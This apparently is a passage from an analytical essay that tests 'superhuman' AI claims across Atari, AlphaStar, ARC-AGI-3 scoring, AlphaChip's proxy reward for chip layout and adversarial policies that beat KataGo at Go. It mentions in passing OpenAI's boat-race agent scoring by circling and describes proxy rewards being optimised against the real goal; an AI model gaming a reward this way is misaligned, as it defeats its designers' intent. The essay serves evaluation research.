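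Days of play = frames / (108,000 × 2 × 24)

Agent57's 100 billion frames come to about 53 years of play. The tester's two hours come to 432,000 frames, so Agent57 had more than 200,000 times as much practice. Later programs needed much less. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes an agent that outscored the tester in all 57 games after 505 million frames, or about 97 days of play by Fan's formula, even with the emulator randomly repeating actions.

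Fan argues that a superhuman agent should surpass people in learning speed as well as final performance. That standard is reasonable for claims about learning but too strict for claims about skill. A program that plays better chess than anyone alive is superhuman at chess, even if it needed millions of games to learn.

Counting frames also leaves out what people know before they start. Toromanoff and colleagues note that Atari's designers relied on players knowing that ladders are for climbing and skulls are dangerous. An agent that starts with random settings has to discover this from the score. The tester had years of experience with things like ladders before those two hours, and nobody has a good way to convert that experience into frames.

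A little human practice can change the result of a comparison. *Learning Time-Sensitive Strategies in Space Fortress* (2018) had 117 people play 20 rounds each of a game about attacking a fortress in space. In the harder version, their average score was −169 over all 20 rounds but 216 over the last five. The best single human score was 2,314, and the trained agents' average was higher than that. In an easier version, where the ship turns towards the fortress automatically, the best human score was 3,000 and no agent matched it. Testing only the harder version, or reporting only average human scores, could have led to a much more sweeping claim.

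### AlphaStar's controls and view of the map

The Atari tester and DQN played on the same emulator, but DeepMind's AlphaStar had a different view of the game from its human opponents. It played StarCraft II, in which players command armies in real time. In matches that DeepMind announced in January 2019, AlphaStar beat the professional players TLO and MaNa 5–0 each. It could read the details of every visible unit on the map at once, while its opponents had to move the camera to see different parts of the map.

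Average actions per minute is a poor measure of speed in this game. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280, fewer than either professional, but people make many clicks that have no effect, whereas AlphaStar's were precise. It could also act much faster than its average during a battle, when speed matters most. A fast and accurate player can win battles with a plan that would fail for a slower one, so the matches could not show how much of AlphaStar's success came from strategy and how much from its control of individual units.

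DeepMind also trained a version that had to move a camera, and MaNa beat it in a live game. That version had trained for only seven days, and the loss was a single game, so it does not show that the wide view decided the earlier matches. Later in 2019, AlphaStar played online against ordinary opponents, with a camera and a limit of 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, and placed above 99.8% of ranked players. That result is more modest than beating professionals 10–0, but it is better evidence of skill at the game as people play it.

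### Two scores for the same language model

The same dispute now concerns language models. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and are scored on how few actions they need compared with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra reached that score on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

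The setups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that on the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves its private reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions so that the model can reuse earlier work. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, scored at best 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. With reasoning turned off, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. The setup affected this model's scores more than the amount of reasoning did.

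OpenAI had already complained about the standard setup. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official software and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. They argue that these settings match how people use OpenAI's products. ARC Prize replies that a common, minimal setup allows a fair comparison between companies, and it now publishes both scores.

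Both positions are reasonable because they concern different comparisons. The standard setup is better for ranking models from different companies, since none of them gets special treatment. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a human player remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, which is a very large increase. Astra's 99.9% came from the adapted setup, so the difference between it and Sol's 7.8% is not entirely due to a better model.

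For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it excludes anyone who got stuck. This makes the baseline harder to match than the typical participant's performance, and OpenAI estimates that the average participant would score 48% on the public games. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. It was therefore more efficient than a typical successful player, which is a stronger result than beating the average participant. This result does not show that the model would beat the best puzzle solvers.

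### When average skill is the right standard

Defenders of the tester baseline can reply that a world record is the wrong standard for many claims. In 2015, DeepMind wanted to show that one learning method could play many different games well. A newcomer with two hours of practice in each game is a sensible comparison for that, whereas a record holder may have spent years on a single game. ARC Prize tests ordinary people for a similar reason, since it defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Practical decisions also often require a comparison with the average person. For example, a city considering driverless taxis needs to know whether they crash less often than ordinary drivers.

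This reply is right as long as the claim names the standard. "Better than a newcomer with two hours of practice" accurately describes many Atari results, which were remarkable for a program that learned from the screen. Calling the same results "superhuman" is misleading, because most readers take that to mean better than any person.

A stronger human baseline can also reveal more about a reward, as it did in Bank Heist, but only when the score measures what people want. A stronger baseline would not have exposed the fault in OpenAI's boat race, where the boat scored more by going in circles.

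## Whether the rewarded measure tracks the real goal: chip layout

Unlike OpenAI's boat race, chip layout has a measure of success separate from the reward. Engineers can run a finished layout through commercial design software to find out how fast the chip would run and how much power it would use. That is far too slow to do during training, so researchers reward a quick estimate and check the real result afterwards. Comparing the two shows whether a higher reward meant a better chip.

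### Macro placement and Google's claim

A modern chip contains large ready-made blocks called macros, mostly memory, and many more small logic gates called standard cells. Macro placement means deciding where the macros go on the chip. Software then fits the standard cells into the remaining space and routes wires between everything. Poor macro placement can cause long wires and crowded areas that the later steps cannot fix.

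In June 2021 researchers at Google reported in *Nature* that a reinforcement learning system could place macros in under six hours. They called the resulting layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics", including power, performance and area. According to *Updates Spark Uproar* in Communications of the ACM, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean went further in 2024 and called them "superhuman chip layouts". Google released code for the method in 2022 as Circuit Training and renamed the method AlphaChip in 2024.

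The main independent tests come from the University of California, San Diego. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues compared Google's code with other methods in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). After Google objected to how they ran the comparison, they repeated and extended it in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which an engineering journal accepted in December 2025.

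Both studies evaluate a layout using the design software's measurements after every wire is in place. Routed wirelength is the total length of wire. Timing depends on whether each signal arrives within one tick of the chip's clock. Engineers report how late the latest signal arrives (worst negative slack) and the total lateness of all late signals (total negative slack).

### A reward for an unfinished chip

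AlphaChip divides the chip's surface into a grid and places one macro at a time. The state is the layout so far, and the action is a free grid position for the next macro. The reward is zero until the last macro is in place. A simple algorithm then positions the standard cells in clusters, pulling connected clusters together and pushing overlapping ones apart. Another program calculates a proxy cost for the layout, and the final reward is the negative of that cost.

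The San Diego tests used this formula:

Proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

The wirelength term is an estimate made before any wires exist. For each set of points that need connecting, the program draws the smallest rectangle that contains them and adds its width to its height. Points at (0, 0), (4, 1) and (2, 3) fit in a rectangle 4 wide and 3 high, so the estimate is 7. The program averages these estimates over the whole design and divides by the width plus height of the chip. The density term is the average over the fullest 10% of grid cells, and the congestion term is the average of the highest 5% of wiring-demand values.

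AlphaZero also received one number at the end of each game, but it was the game's actual result. AlphaChip's number is based on a proxy cost, which is a forecast of how a chip will turn out. Markov (2024) points out in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that the proxy cost is calculated without analyzing signal delays, although timing was among the improvements Google reported.

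Shorter wires usually mean shorter delays, but the average length can fall even when the wires that matter most get longer. For example, a change might shorten nine connections by 1 unit each and lengthen a tenth by 5. The total falls by 4, so the reward rises. If the tenth connection was already the slowest on the chip, the clock has to run more slowly.

Rewarding the final measurements would avoid this problem, but it would take too long. A training run in the updated San Diego study lasted up to 400 rounds of 256 layouts, or 102,400 in total. If the design software needed just one hour for each layout, measuring them all would take one machine nearly 12 years. *See it to Place it* (2026) notes that the full process can take weeks for one realistic design.

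### A better reward and a worse chip

BlackParrot is an open-source processor design with 220 macros. Cheng and colleagues laid it out with several methods in an old 45-nanometre manufacturing technology and measured each finished design. They started AlphaChip from a model Google had already trained on other chips. The table is sorted by proxy cost, where lower is better.

| Method | Proxy cost | Routed wire (million micrometres) | Latest signal (picoseconds late) | Total lateness (nanoseconds) |
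|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 230 | 3,013 |
| AlphaChip | 0.970 | 33.2 | 230 | 1,486 |
| Commercial placer from Cadence | 1.024 | 23.1 | 144 | 356 |
| RePlAce, an academic program | 1.151 | 26.9 | 191 | 868 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 97 | 322 |

AlphaChip's layout has a much lower proxy cost than the human expert's, but it uses 28% more wire and its signals are late by more than four times as much in total. The target was one clock tick every 1.3 nanoseconds. AlphaChip's slowest signal misses that target by 230 picoseconds, so its layout could run at about 654 megahertz, compared with about 716 megahertz for the human expert's.

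The other rows make the mismatch look worse. The human layout has the highest proxy cost of the five and the least total lateness, while the annealing layout has the lowest proxy cost and the most lateness. In nine of the ten pairs of layouts, the one with the lower proxy cost has worse timing. This kind of reversal makes a proxy hackable, as Skalse and colleagues define the term.

We can trace AlphaChip's advantage to particular terms of the formula:

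| Term | AlphaChip | Human expert | Effect on AlphaChip's cost relative to the human's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wirelength | 0.066 | 0.054 | +0.012 |
| 0.5 × density | 0.378 | 0.579 | −0.201 |
| 0.5 × congestion | 0.527 | 0.630 | −0.103 |

The wirelength estimate correctly ranked the human layout higher, but density and congestion outweighed it about 25 to 1 because AlphaChip had spread the components out more evenly. On this design, the extra space apparently did not make up for the longer wiring.

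The human layout would have the lower cost if density and congestion each had a weight below about 0.02. Cheng and colleagues used 0.5 for both on the advice of Google engineers. They found that the *Nature* paper gives both weights as 0.01, whereas Google's released code used 1.0 for density and 0.5 for congestion. With weights of 0.01, AlphaChip's layout would have a cost of 0.084 and the human layout 0.078. Which layout counts as better therefore depends heavily on the choice of these two weights. The comparison does not show that the lower weights are right, because a system trained on them would have produced a different layout, and the *Nature* paper may have scaled the terms differently.

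Cheng and colleagues tested three designs in three technologies, so BlackParrot in 45 nanometres is one case out of nine. On the two larger designs, the human experts beat AlphaChip on the final measurements in five cases out of six, again despite worse proxy costs. AlphaChip did better on the smallest design, a processor called Ariane. In a 7-nanometre technology, AlphaChip's layout needed 14% less wire than the human's, although its total lateness was still greater (105 nanoseconds against 82).

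### How often the proxy picks the better layout

A human and a program may produce very different kinds of layout, so comparing methods does not isolate the effect of proxy cost. Cheng and colleagues therefore also collected 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane, all with a proxy cost below 1.0, and checked whether those with lower costs made better chips.

They used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares how the proxy and the final measurement rank each pair of layouts. The correlation is the share of pairs on which the two measures agree minus the share on which they disagree. It is 1 if the measures always agree, −1 if they never do, and 0 if the proxy predicts the better layout no more often than a coin toss would.

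| Final measurement | Correlation with proxy cost | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Routed wirelength | 0.40 | 70% |
| Power | 0.32 | 66% |
| Total lateness | 0.09 | 55% |
| Latest signal | 0.05 | 53% |

With 30 layouts, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.13, positive or negative. The correlations for wirelength and power are clearly above that, but the two for timing are not. The paper concludes that this proxy is not a sound target for chip design.

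That conclusion is a little too strong, because the correlation covers only layouts with low costs and is weaker there than it would be over all layouts. A measure can separate good layouts from terrible ones and still fail to rank the good ones. The restriction is fair, though, since an optimiser does most of its searching among good layouts.

The paper also lists nine repeated training runs on the same design, and the proxy does better on these than on the larger sample. Proxy costs ranged from 0.934 to 0.965, while total lateness ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. In 31 of the 36 possible pairs, the layout with the lower proxy cost also had less lateness. Nine runs are not many, and I know of no explanation for the difference. Perhaps the proxy can distinguish a successful run of AlphaChip from a failed one, even though it is unreliable for layouts made in another way.

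### Annealing, commercial software and the cost of computing

Even if the proxy is flawed, AlphaChip might be exceptionally good at minimising it. Simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, provides a test of this because it can minimise the same cost. It starts with a complete layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that lowers the cost and, at first, some that raise it, which helps it escape layouts that no single change can improve. The standard version accepts an increase of Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. The chance of accepting an increase of 0.005 is 37% when T is 0.005 and less than 1% when T is 0.001.

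Cheng and colleagues ran 80 such searches at once, and nine times during each run they replaced the weaker layouts with copies of the best eight. Annealing reached the lowest proxy cost of any method in six of the nine cases, and some version of AlphaChip did so in the other three. Annealing's layouts also used less wire than the pre-trained AlphaChip's in seven of the nine cases.

AlphaChip did best against annealing on timing. On BlackParrot in 45 nanometres, its total lateness was half that of annealing, even though its proxy cost was worse. The paper says AlphaChip had less lateness in six of the nine cases, but its results table shows annealing ahead in four, so AlphaChip can have been ahead in at most five.

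Even some of those wins may be luck. On the 7-nanometre Ariane design, AlphaChip's total lateness was 105 nanoseconds and annealing's was 141. When the team repeated the annealing with ten random starts, lateness ranged from 37 to 141 nanoseconds, and five of the ten runs beat AlphaChip. The comparison had used the worst run. Over repeated runs, annealing averaged 94 nanoseconds, compared with 160 for a version of AlphaChip without pre-training.

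The Cadence placer produced the shortest routed wires in eight of the nine cases, and in the ninth its wires were 2% longer than annealing's. AlphaChip had less total lateness than the Cadence placer in three cases, including Ariane in 45 nanometres, where its total was 52 nanoseconds against 197. A team that cared only about timing on that design should have chosen AlphaChip over the Cadence placer, though the human expert's layout was slightly better than both, at 47 nanoseconds.

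The methods also used very different amounts of computing. The study counts one graphics processor as ten ordinary processors, a conversion taken from Google's own analysis. By that measure, AlphaChip used 21,507 processor-hours to lay out BlackParrot, annealing used 896, and the Cadence placer used less than 3. At the cloud prices quoted in the study, AlphaChip's run would cost about $2,100 and the annealing run about $36. The human experts took less than 12 hours for each design. AlphaChip's figure excludes Google's pre-training of the model. Markov criticizes the *Nature* paper's figure of "under six hours" for a similar omission, since it left out pre-training on 20 other blocks.

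AlphaChip usually did not get the best score even on its own reward, so these results are not a clear case of a system setting a record without doing the intended task. Simulated annealing could match its search with less compute, and better scores on the proxy reward did not reliably lead to better chips. These problems are separate, and fixing one would not fix the other.

### Google's case

In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, three of AlphaChip's creators, replied to the first San Diego study (2023) and to Markov. Their main complaint was that the study had not tested their method. AlphaChip is meant to improve with experience, but the study made it learn every design from scratch. They compared this to evaluating a version of AlphaGo that had never seen a game of Go. In Google's own tests on Ariane, a system without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the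 result that a pre-trained one produced in 6.

They also objected that the San Diego team had used less computing power than the *Nature* paper, with 26 programs collecting experience instead of 512 and 8 graphics processors instead of 16. Training had not run to completion in any of the four cases with published training curves. Two showed signs of instability, and two stopped while the system was still improving.

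Another objection was that the designs used 45- and 12-nanometre technology, while Google works at 7 nanometres and below. In newer generations, wiring becomes congested at lower densities, so the right balance between wirelength, density and congestion may be different. By this argument, the BlackParrot result shows that the weights were wrong for an old technology, not that the method rewards the wrong things. The arithmetic above supports this objection somewhat, since the weights determined which layout looked better.

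Goldie and colleagues reply that a weak positive correlation between the proxy and the final chip measurements is normal. Language models learn by predicting the next word, which is also a noisy guide to what people want from them. They add that the first study considered one old design and excluded most of its own results with a cutoff of 0.9. They also say that a separate team at Nvidia found that similar proxies did correlate with final measurements.

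Google also has evidence that does not depend on the proxy. In May 2020 it ran a blind comparison on 20 blocks of its tensor processing units (TPUs), the chips it designs for AI. The engineer responsible for each block ranked anonymous layouts using only their final measurements, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial placer on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. Against another, it won on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. AlphaChip produced the best layout most often, and human experts came second. The test was well designed and measured what matters, but licensing terms prevent Google from publishing the details of the commercial comparison, and nobody outside the company can repeat it.

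Finally, Google uses the layouts in its own chips. *That Chip Has Sailed* reports that Google sent 10 AlphaChip layouts for manufacture in its TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the later Trillium chip, and adopted 7 in its Axion processors. MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, has said it extended the method for its own products. Goldie and colleagues think it absurd to suggest that Google would put inferior layouts into a multi-billion-dollar project to support a research paper, and they report that the TPU team took a long time to trust the method.

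Production use is good evidence that AlphaChip can produce competitive layouts. It is weaker evidence that the reward tracks chip quality, because engineers see the final measurements before they commit to a layout. Total lateness varied almost sixfold across the nine repeated runs on Ariane, so a company that made several layouts, measured them properly and kept the best could get good chips from a mediocre proxy. Google's success and San Diego's correlations could therefore both be real, because the engineers' final choice could make up for what the reward leaves out.

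### What the updated study settled

Cheng and colleagues list Google's objections and consider every one of them fully answered. That is true of some but not all.

| Google's objection | Change in the updated study | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Used Google's released pre-trained model, and also pre-trained its own | Google has not released the TPU blocks it trained on |
| Too little computing | 256 collecting programs instead of 26, with longer runs | Still 8 graphics processors, where *Nature* reports 16 |
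| Training stopped too early | Up to 400 rounds instead of 200, with repeated attempts | Some runs on large designs still failed |
| Old technologies only | Added 7-nanometre designs | The complete 7-nanometre tests use an academic model of the technology |
| Rewrote parts of the method | Google's own program calculates the reported proxy costs | Google has published that program only in compiled form |

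The remaining gap in computing resources probably matters little. Google's engineers had recommended the 8-processor setup and had written that adding data-collecting programs speeds up training without changing the quality of the result. The San Diego team also trained AlphaChip on the one 7-nanometre design that Google has published, and it reached a proxy cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 calculated from Google's reference run. A faulty setup is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

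Pre-training helped, as Google had said it would. It shortened the wire in AlphaChip's BlackParrot layout from 47.8 to 33.2 million micrometres and lowered the proxy cost from 1.057 to 0.970, although total lateness rose from 1,203 to 1,486 nanoseconds. The pre-trained model also succeeded on a version of Google's design enlarged to 532 macros, where training from scratch failed completely. But the San Diego team did not find the large time saving that Google had reported on Ariane. Annealing also did better than the pre-trained model on the enlarged design, using 12% less estimated wire and taking 10 hours instead of 189. That comparison is relevant because Google says it has used AlphaChip on blocks with more than 500 macros.

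The new results favour Google on one point, the role of the commercial tool. Before AlphaChip starts, its software groups the standard cells, and Google used rough positions from a commercial tool to do this. The 2023 study found that these positions could reduce the final wirelength by up to 10%, which led to suspicion that the tool was partly responsible for AlphaChip's results. Google tested one TPU block without the positions and found no loss of quality. The San Diego team, using the newer code and a different design, also found that they made little difference.

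The updated study evaluates the method as published in 2021. Google now recommends placing the standard cells with a newer program called DREAMPlace instead of the original pulling-and-pushing algorithm. The San Diego team left DREAMPlace out of its main comparison because it wanted to test the original claim, so its results do not show how well the current version works. Jiang, Songhori and colleagues (2021) switched to DREAMPlace in *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* and compared the result with academic placers on public designs. Markov notes that those designs have only a handful of macros each, compared with hundreds in the designs his article considers.

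The *Nature* paper reported final measurements for five TPU blocks, but nobody outside Google can check its comparison with human designers because Google has released neither the blocks nor the human layouts. Markov adds that the paper did not describe the designers' qualifications or how much effort they had made. As with the Atari tester, the meaning of the result depends on how strong the human baseline was. An outside team can show that AlphaChip loses to experts on BlackParrot, but not that it lost to Google's engineers on a TPU. When Communications of the ACM asked Google for results on public benchmarks in 2024, the company did not provide any.

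The journals have not resolved the matter either. In September 2023 *Nature* added a note to the paper saying that its performance claims were in question. The journal completed its inquiry in April 2024, and Goldie and colleagues say an editor told them there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024 it removed the note and published an addendum describing the method in more detail. Markov replied that the addendum addressed none of his major concerns.

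Markov's own article is now under investigation too. Its publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), has attached an expression of concern and is examining its content and the transparency of its disclosures. Goldie and colleagues had complained that Markov did not disclose that he helped write one of the two studies the article relied on, or that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. The San Diego measurements do not depend on Markov's article, and their code and data are public. Kahng also helped create RePlAce, one of the programs in the comparison, but it did not perform best.

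### Other placers and other rewards

Other learned placers share AlphaChip's problem. In *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) built ChiPBench, a benchmark of 20 circuits, including general-purpose, graphics and AI processors. They ran six leading AI placement methods on it and measured the power, performance and area of the final designs. They describe the results as unsatisfactory, and report that the quick measures researchers usually publish often do not match the quality of the finished chip. Those measures overlook how regularly the macros are arranged and how data flows between them, both of which turned out to matter a great deal.

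ChiPBench makes it harder to attribute the San Diego results to how one team used one program. It also suggests why a human expert's layout can score worse on the proxy yet produce a better chip. Experts pay attention to regularity and data flow, and AlphaChip's cost function has no term for either.

*See it to Place it* defends wirelength as a target because long wires physically cause delay and power use, and because measuring the finished chip would mix the quality of the placement with the effects of later design steps. This is a reasonable defence of using wirelength to compare research methods, and the correlation of 0.40 gives it some support, but it doesn't justify calling a layout superhuman before anyone has routed it. The paper doesn't rely on estimated wirelength alone, and also takes four designs through full routing. In November 2026, *DiversePlace* still described estimated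 wirelength as the usual target for learned placers, because the final measurements take too much computation to use in training.

The most direct test of the reward itself is also from 2026. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, blame the gap between learned placers and experts mainly on reward design. Instead of writing a better formula, they tried to learn the reward from 50 layouts of a single design that a human expert had helped to produce. They treated each finished layout as if the expert had placed its macros one at a time. In one version, they trained a model to give the expert's position for each macro a higher score than a random legal position:

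Maximise the average of log σ(r(s, a₁) − r(s, a₂))

Here s is the layout so far, a₁ is the expert's choice, a₂ is the random one, r is the learned reward, and σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues also trained a second version of the reward on whole sequences of expert placements. They then used each reward to train a placer with the same neural network as MaskPlace, an earlier system that rewards short estimated wirelength.

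On the training designs, both versions outperformed MaskPlace and came close to the experts. On a set that included designs not used in training, the second version reduced routed wirelength by 5.4% on average and cut the overflow of wires in crowded areas by more than 70%. Because the network was the same, the better results are good evidence that the wirelength reward had limited MaskPlace's performance.

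A learned reward is still a proxy, however. The first version recognised the expert's choices almost perfectly on the designs it had learned from, and clearly better than the second did. But on Ariane, it produced chips with worse wiring and timing. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the model had learned the details of the expert's layouts too closely. If they had chosen the reward that better matched the expert, they would have picked the one that made the worse chip.

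## Whether the skill survives an opponent that looks for flaws: Go

Google's reward for chip layout was a forecast of what engineers wanted. In Go, the reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss expresses the goal itself. If a program trained on this reward still has a serious weakness, the cause cannot be a mismatch between reward and goal. Such a weakness was found in KataGo, a free program that was the strongest publicly available Go player in 2022.

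### What self-play optimises

A Go program's expected return, J(π, σ), depends on both its policy π and its opponent σ. KataGo learns through self-play, as AlphaZero did, so training improves J(π, σ) only for opponents that play much like the program. Self-play does not measure how the program would do against an opponent that plays very differently.

Exploitability measures that worst case:

Exploitability of π = max over σ of J(σ, π) − v

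The first term is the best average result any opponent could get against π, and v is what that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. If the rules treat both players alike, v is 0. A policy with zero exploitability may not beat weak players by much, but no opponent can beat it on average.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how far this can differ from average strength. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and tournament players choose scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each.

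| Policy | Average result in the tournament | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | +0.4 | 1 |
| Rock half the time, paper and scissors a quarter each | +0.1 | 0.25 |
| Each a third of the time | 0 | 0 |

In this tournament, always playing rock does best and the policy that nobody can exploit comes last, even though an opponent who always played paper would beat rock every time.

There were reasons to expect self-play to make a Go program hard to exploit. Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge on a policy that no opponent can exploit. Czarnecki and colleagues had also argued that in games like Go, cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A become rarer as players improve.

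### Training an attacker

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this by training a second neural network to beat KataGo. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many to calculate exploitability exactly, but any successful attacker shows that it is at least a certain size. They trained the attacker as follows:

1. They froze KataGo, so that it could not learn from its losses.
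2. They gave the attacker random settings and had it play KataGo repeatedly, learning only from its own moves.
3. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Wang and colleagues could run that network on any position, but the attack did not use its internal settings.
4. They began with an early version of KataGo and switched to stronger ones as the attacker improved, then let KataGo search further ahead.

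The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, by tempting it to pass too early. This ended the game while the attacker was ahead under KataGo's computer scoring rules. Before counting, human players normally remove stones that cannot survive, so many would have said that KataGo had won. But KataGo had lost under the rules it had trained on. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

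They then trained a new attacker against the corrected program, and this attacker found a much more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a connected loop of stones, then surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo could save the loop by capturing the small group first, but it does not detect the threat. It typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the loop.

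The attack worked even when KataGo searched much further ahead than superhuman play requires. Each step of search, called a visit, extends a line of play and evaluates the result. The attack results are for KataGo without the restriction on passing.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
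| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but not enough to make it a practical defence. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a fast home computer.

If the players take each colour equally often, v is 0, and a win rate of 97.3% gives the attacker an average result of 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946. So although KataGo is one of the strongest Go players ever made, its exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 0.946 out of a possible 1, which is close to that of someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors.

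### A weak player that beats a strong one

The attacker is bad at Go. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat amateurs, but amateurs easily beat the attacker. Such cycles were supposed to disappear at high levels of skill. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, but its losses to amateurs rule out the possibility that Wang and colleagues had simply found a way to train a strong player with less computation.

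Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Even these low rates are higher than one would expect from a player that loses to amateurs. The attacker also still used KataGo's network to predict these programs' moves, so its predictions were often wrong.

People exploited the weakness more reliably. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the attacker's games and learned to set the trap without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server run by someone else. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones, an advantage that would almost certainly let a human professional beat anyone. Other players have since used the trap against several programs, including Tencent's FineArt.

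AlphaZero may well have similar weaknesses. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against a private copy of AlphaZero. The attacker won 90% of games when the copy did not search and 65% when the copy used 800 visits per move.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the trap already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version, even at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against newer versions, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different form of the trap.

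Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after more training, along with two others. For the second defence, they ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and a new attacker then learned to beat KataGo. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play. For the third, they trained a new program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's network was mainly convolutional, so it built up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods.

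They then trained new attackers against each defence. The last column gives the computation used to train the attacker as a percentage of that used to train the defended program.

| Defended program | Type of attack | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Chosen positions, December 2023 | Loop | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
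| Chosen positions, May 2024 | Loop | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Chosen positions, May 2024 | Loop | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | Loop | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, separate attacker | Loop | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Loop | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones, apparently predicting that it can capture one back. But recapturing would repeat an earlier position, which is against the rules. The attacker uses the delay to rescue a group that had seemed lost. KataGo had trained with this rule and even receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

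The defences made attacks harder. The separate attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. After nine rounds, KataGo also beat every earlier attacker in the series, but this did not protect it against new ones, even when the new trap looked almost the same as the old one to a human player.

The repeated rounds also made KataGo weaker in ordinary games, where the original beat the version trained this way 66% of the time at 4,096 visits. Someone who chose between them only by their head-to-head results would have picked the more exploitable program.

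The attacker's 78% win rate against the vision transformer is weaker evidence than it appears. The transformer program had comparatively little training and needed about 32,768 visits to reach the level of top human players, and its attacker used almost five times as much computation as the program itself. The result therefore does not show that a well-trained transformer can be beaten with little computation. The original attacker provides better evidence, because it had never played against this program and still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The weakness can therefore appear without a convolutional network.

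### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu, KataGo's creator, says that extra examples have corrected the vast majority of the loop positions that KataGo used to misjudge. He expects some to remain because loops can combine with so many other features of a position that nobody can supply examples of them all.

In the summer of 2026 KataGo released new networks based on transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports significantly stronger analysis with fewer mistakes in complicated fights, though AI Sensei sells KataGo's analysis to Go players. No one seems to have published an attempt to train an attacker against these networks, so how exploitable they are is still unknown. The earlier vision transformer is a reason not to assume the new design removes the weakness.

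*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a new method that searches for situations in which a trained system does badly, without training an attacker. This could help in Go, where finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them in Tseng and colleagues' repeated rounds. A search that needed less computation would let developers train against many more attacks, but researchers would first have to show that MADRID works on Go.

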